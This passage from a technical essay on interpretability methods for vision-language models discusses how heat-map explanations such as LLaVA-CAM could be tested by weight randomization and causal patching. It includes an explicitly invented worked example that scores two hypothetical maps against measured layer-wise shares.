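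The result of a randomization test can depend on how similarity is measured. For example, the four-patch maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the most important patch differs and their rank correlation is −0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original after randomization, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, about what chance would give.

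No published study seems to have run this check on LLaVA-CAM. For LLaVA-1.5, a researcher could simply keep CLIP and the projector unchanged, randomize Vicuna's layers from the top down, and compute every map for the original answer, since the randomized model would write nonsense. The most interesting map would be that of layer 10 after randomizing only layers 11 to 32, because layer 10's features would be unchanged and only the gradients would be meaningless. If this map still looked similar to the original, it would mostly show the features and reveal little about how the later layers use them.

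### Scoring a claim about layers

None of these tests can show whether visual information converges in shallow layers and diverges in deep ones. Covering a patch changes the input to layer 1, so the effect on the answer combines what all 32 layers do with that patch. The deletion curve could be the same whether the model takes the shirt's color from the image tokens in layer 5 or in layer 20.

A heat map that scores well on image regions may still be poor evidence of which layers use the image, as GLIMPSE shows. Shen gives deeper layers more weight by design. Without this weighting, the rank correlation with human attention fell from 0.250 to −0.167. The weighting evidently makes the maps more plausible, but this doesn't show that the model uses the image mainly in its deeper layers.

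A claim about layers needs a causal measurement for each layer, and causal patching can provide one. For LLaVA-1.5, the test could work as follows:

1. Turn the map into a prediction before intervening. With gradient-weighted attention, for example, one can add up the flow from image tokens to text positions in each block of layers and divide by the total. LLaVA-CAM would first need maps that keep their magnitude.
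2. Take pairs of pictures with different answers. Swap the image tokens' states after a given layer and measure how far the answer moves toward the other picture's answer. This fraction is close to 1 at the input and 0 after the last layer.
3. Calculate how much the fraction drops across each block. The drop is the share of the decisive information that later positions took from the image tokens there.
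4. Add up the absolute differences between the predicted and measured shares, and divide by two. The result is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a completely wrong one.

Suppose the fraction is 1.00 at the input, 0.90 after layer 8, 0.30 after layer 16, 0.05 after layer 24 and 0 after layer 32. Two invented maps would then score:

| Layers | Measured share | Map A | Map B | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
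| 1 to 8 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 9 to 16 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 17 to 24 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 25 to 32 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Error | | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Map A puts most of the flow in the first layers, as an attention curve might, and does worse than guessing that all blocks matter equally. Map B does much better. To be useful for a particular question or task, a map should also beat the model's average profile on other tasks, because anyone who has measured that profile could use it as a guess without drawing a map.

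This would test convergence in the sense of merging. Testing whether the flow concentrates or scatters within the image requires a different measurement. In each layer, one could block the text positions from attending to image tokens, starting with those the layer's map ranks highest, and count how many must be blocked to produce 80% of the effect of blocking all of them. If the flow scatters in the deep layers, the count should rise there along with the entropy of the map. In layers where blocking the whole image has almost no effect, neither the count nor the pattern on the map is meaningful.

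The weight-randomization check could serve as a control for the whole series of maps. If a language model with random weights also produced maps that are focused in shallow layers and scattered in deep ones, the pattern would come from the architecture or the method of drawing the maps, not from anything the model learned about images.
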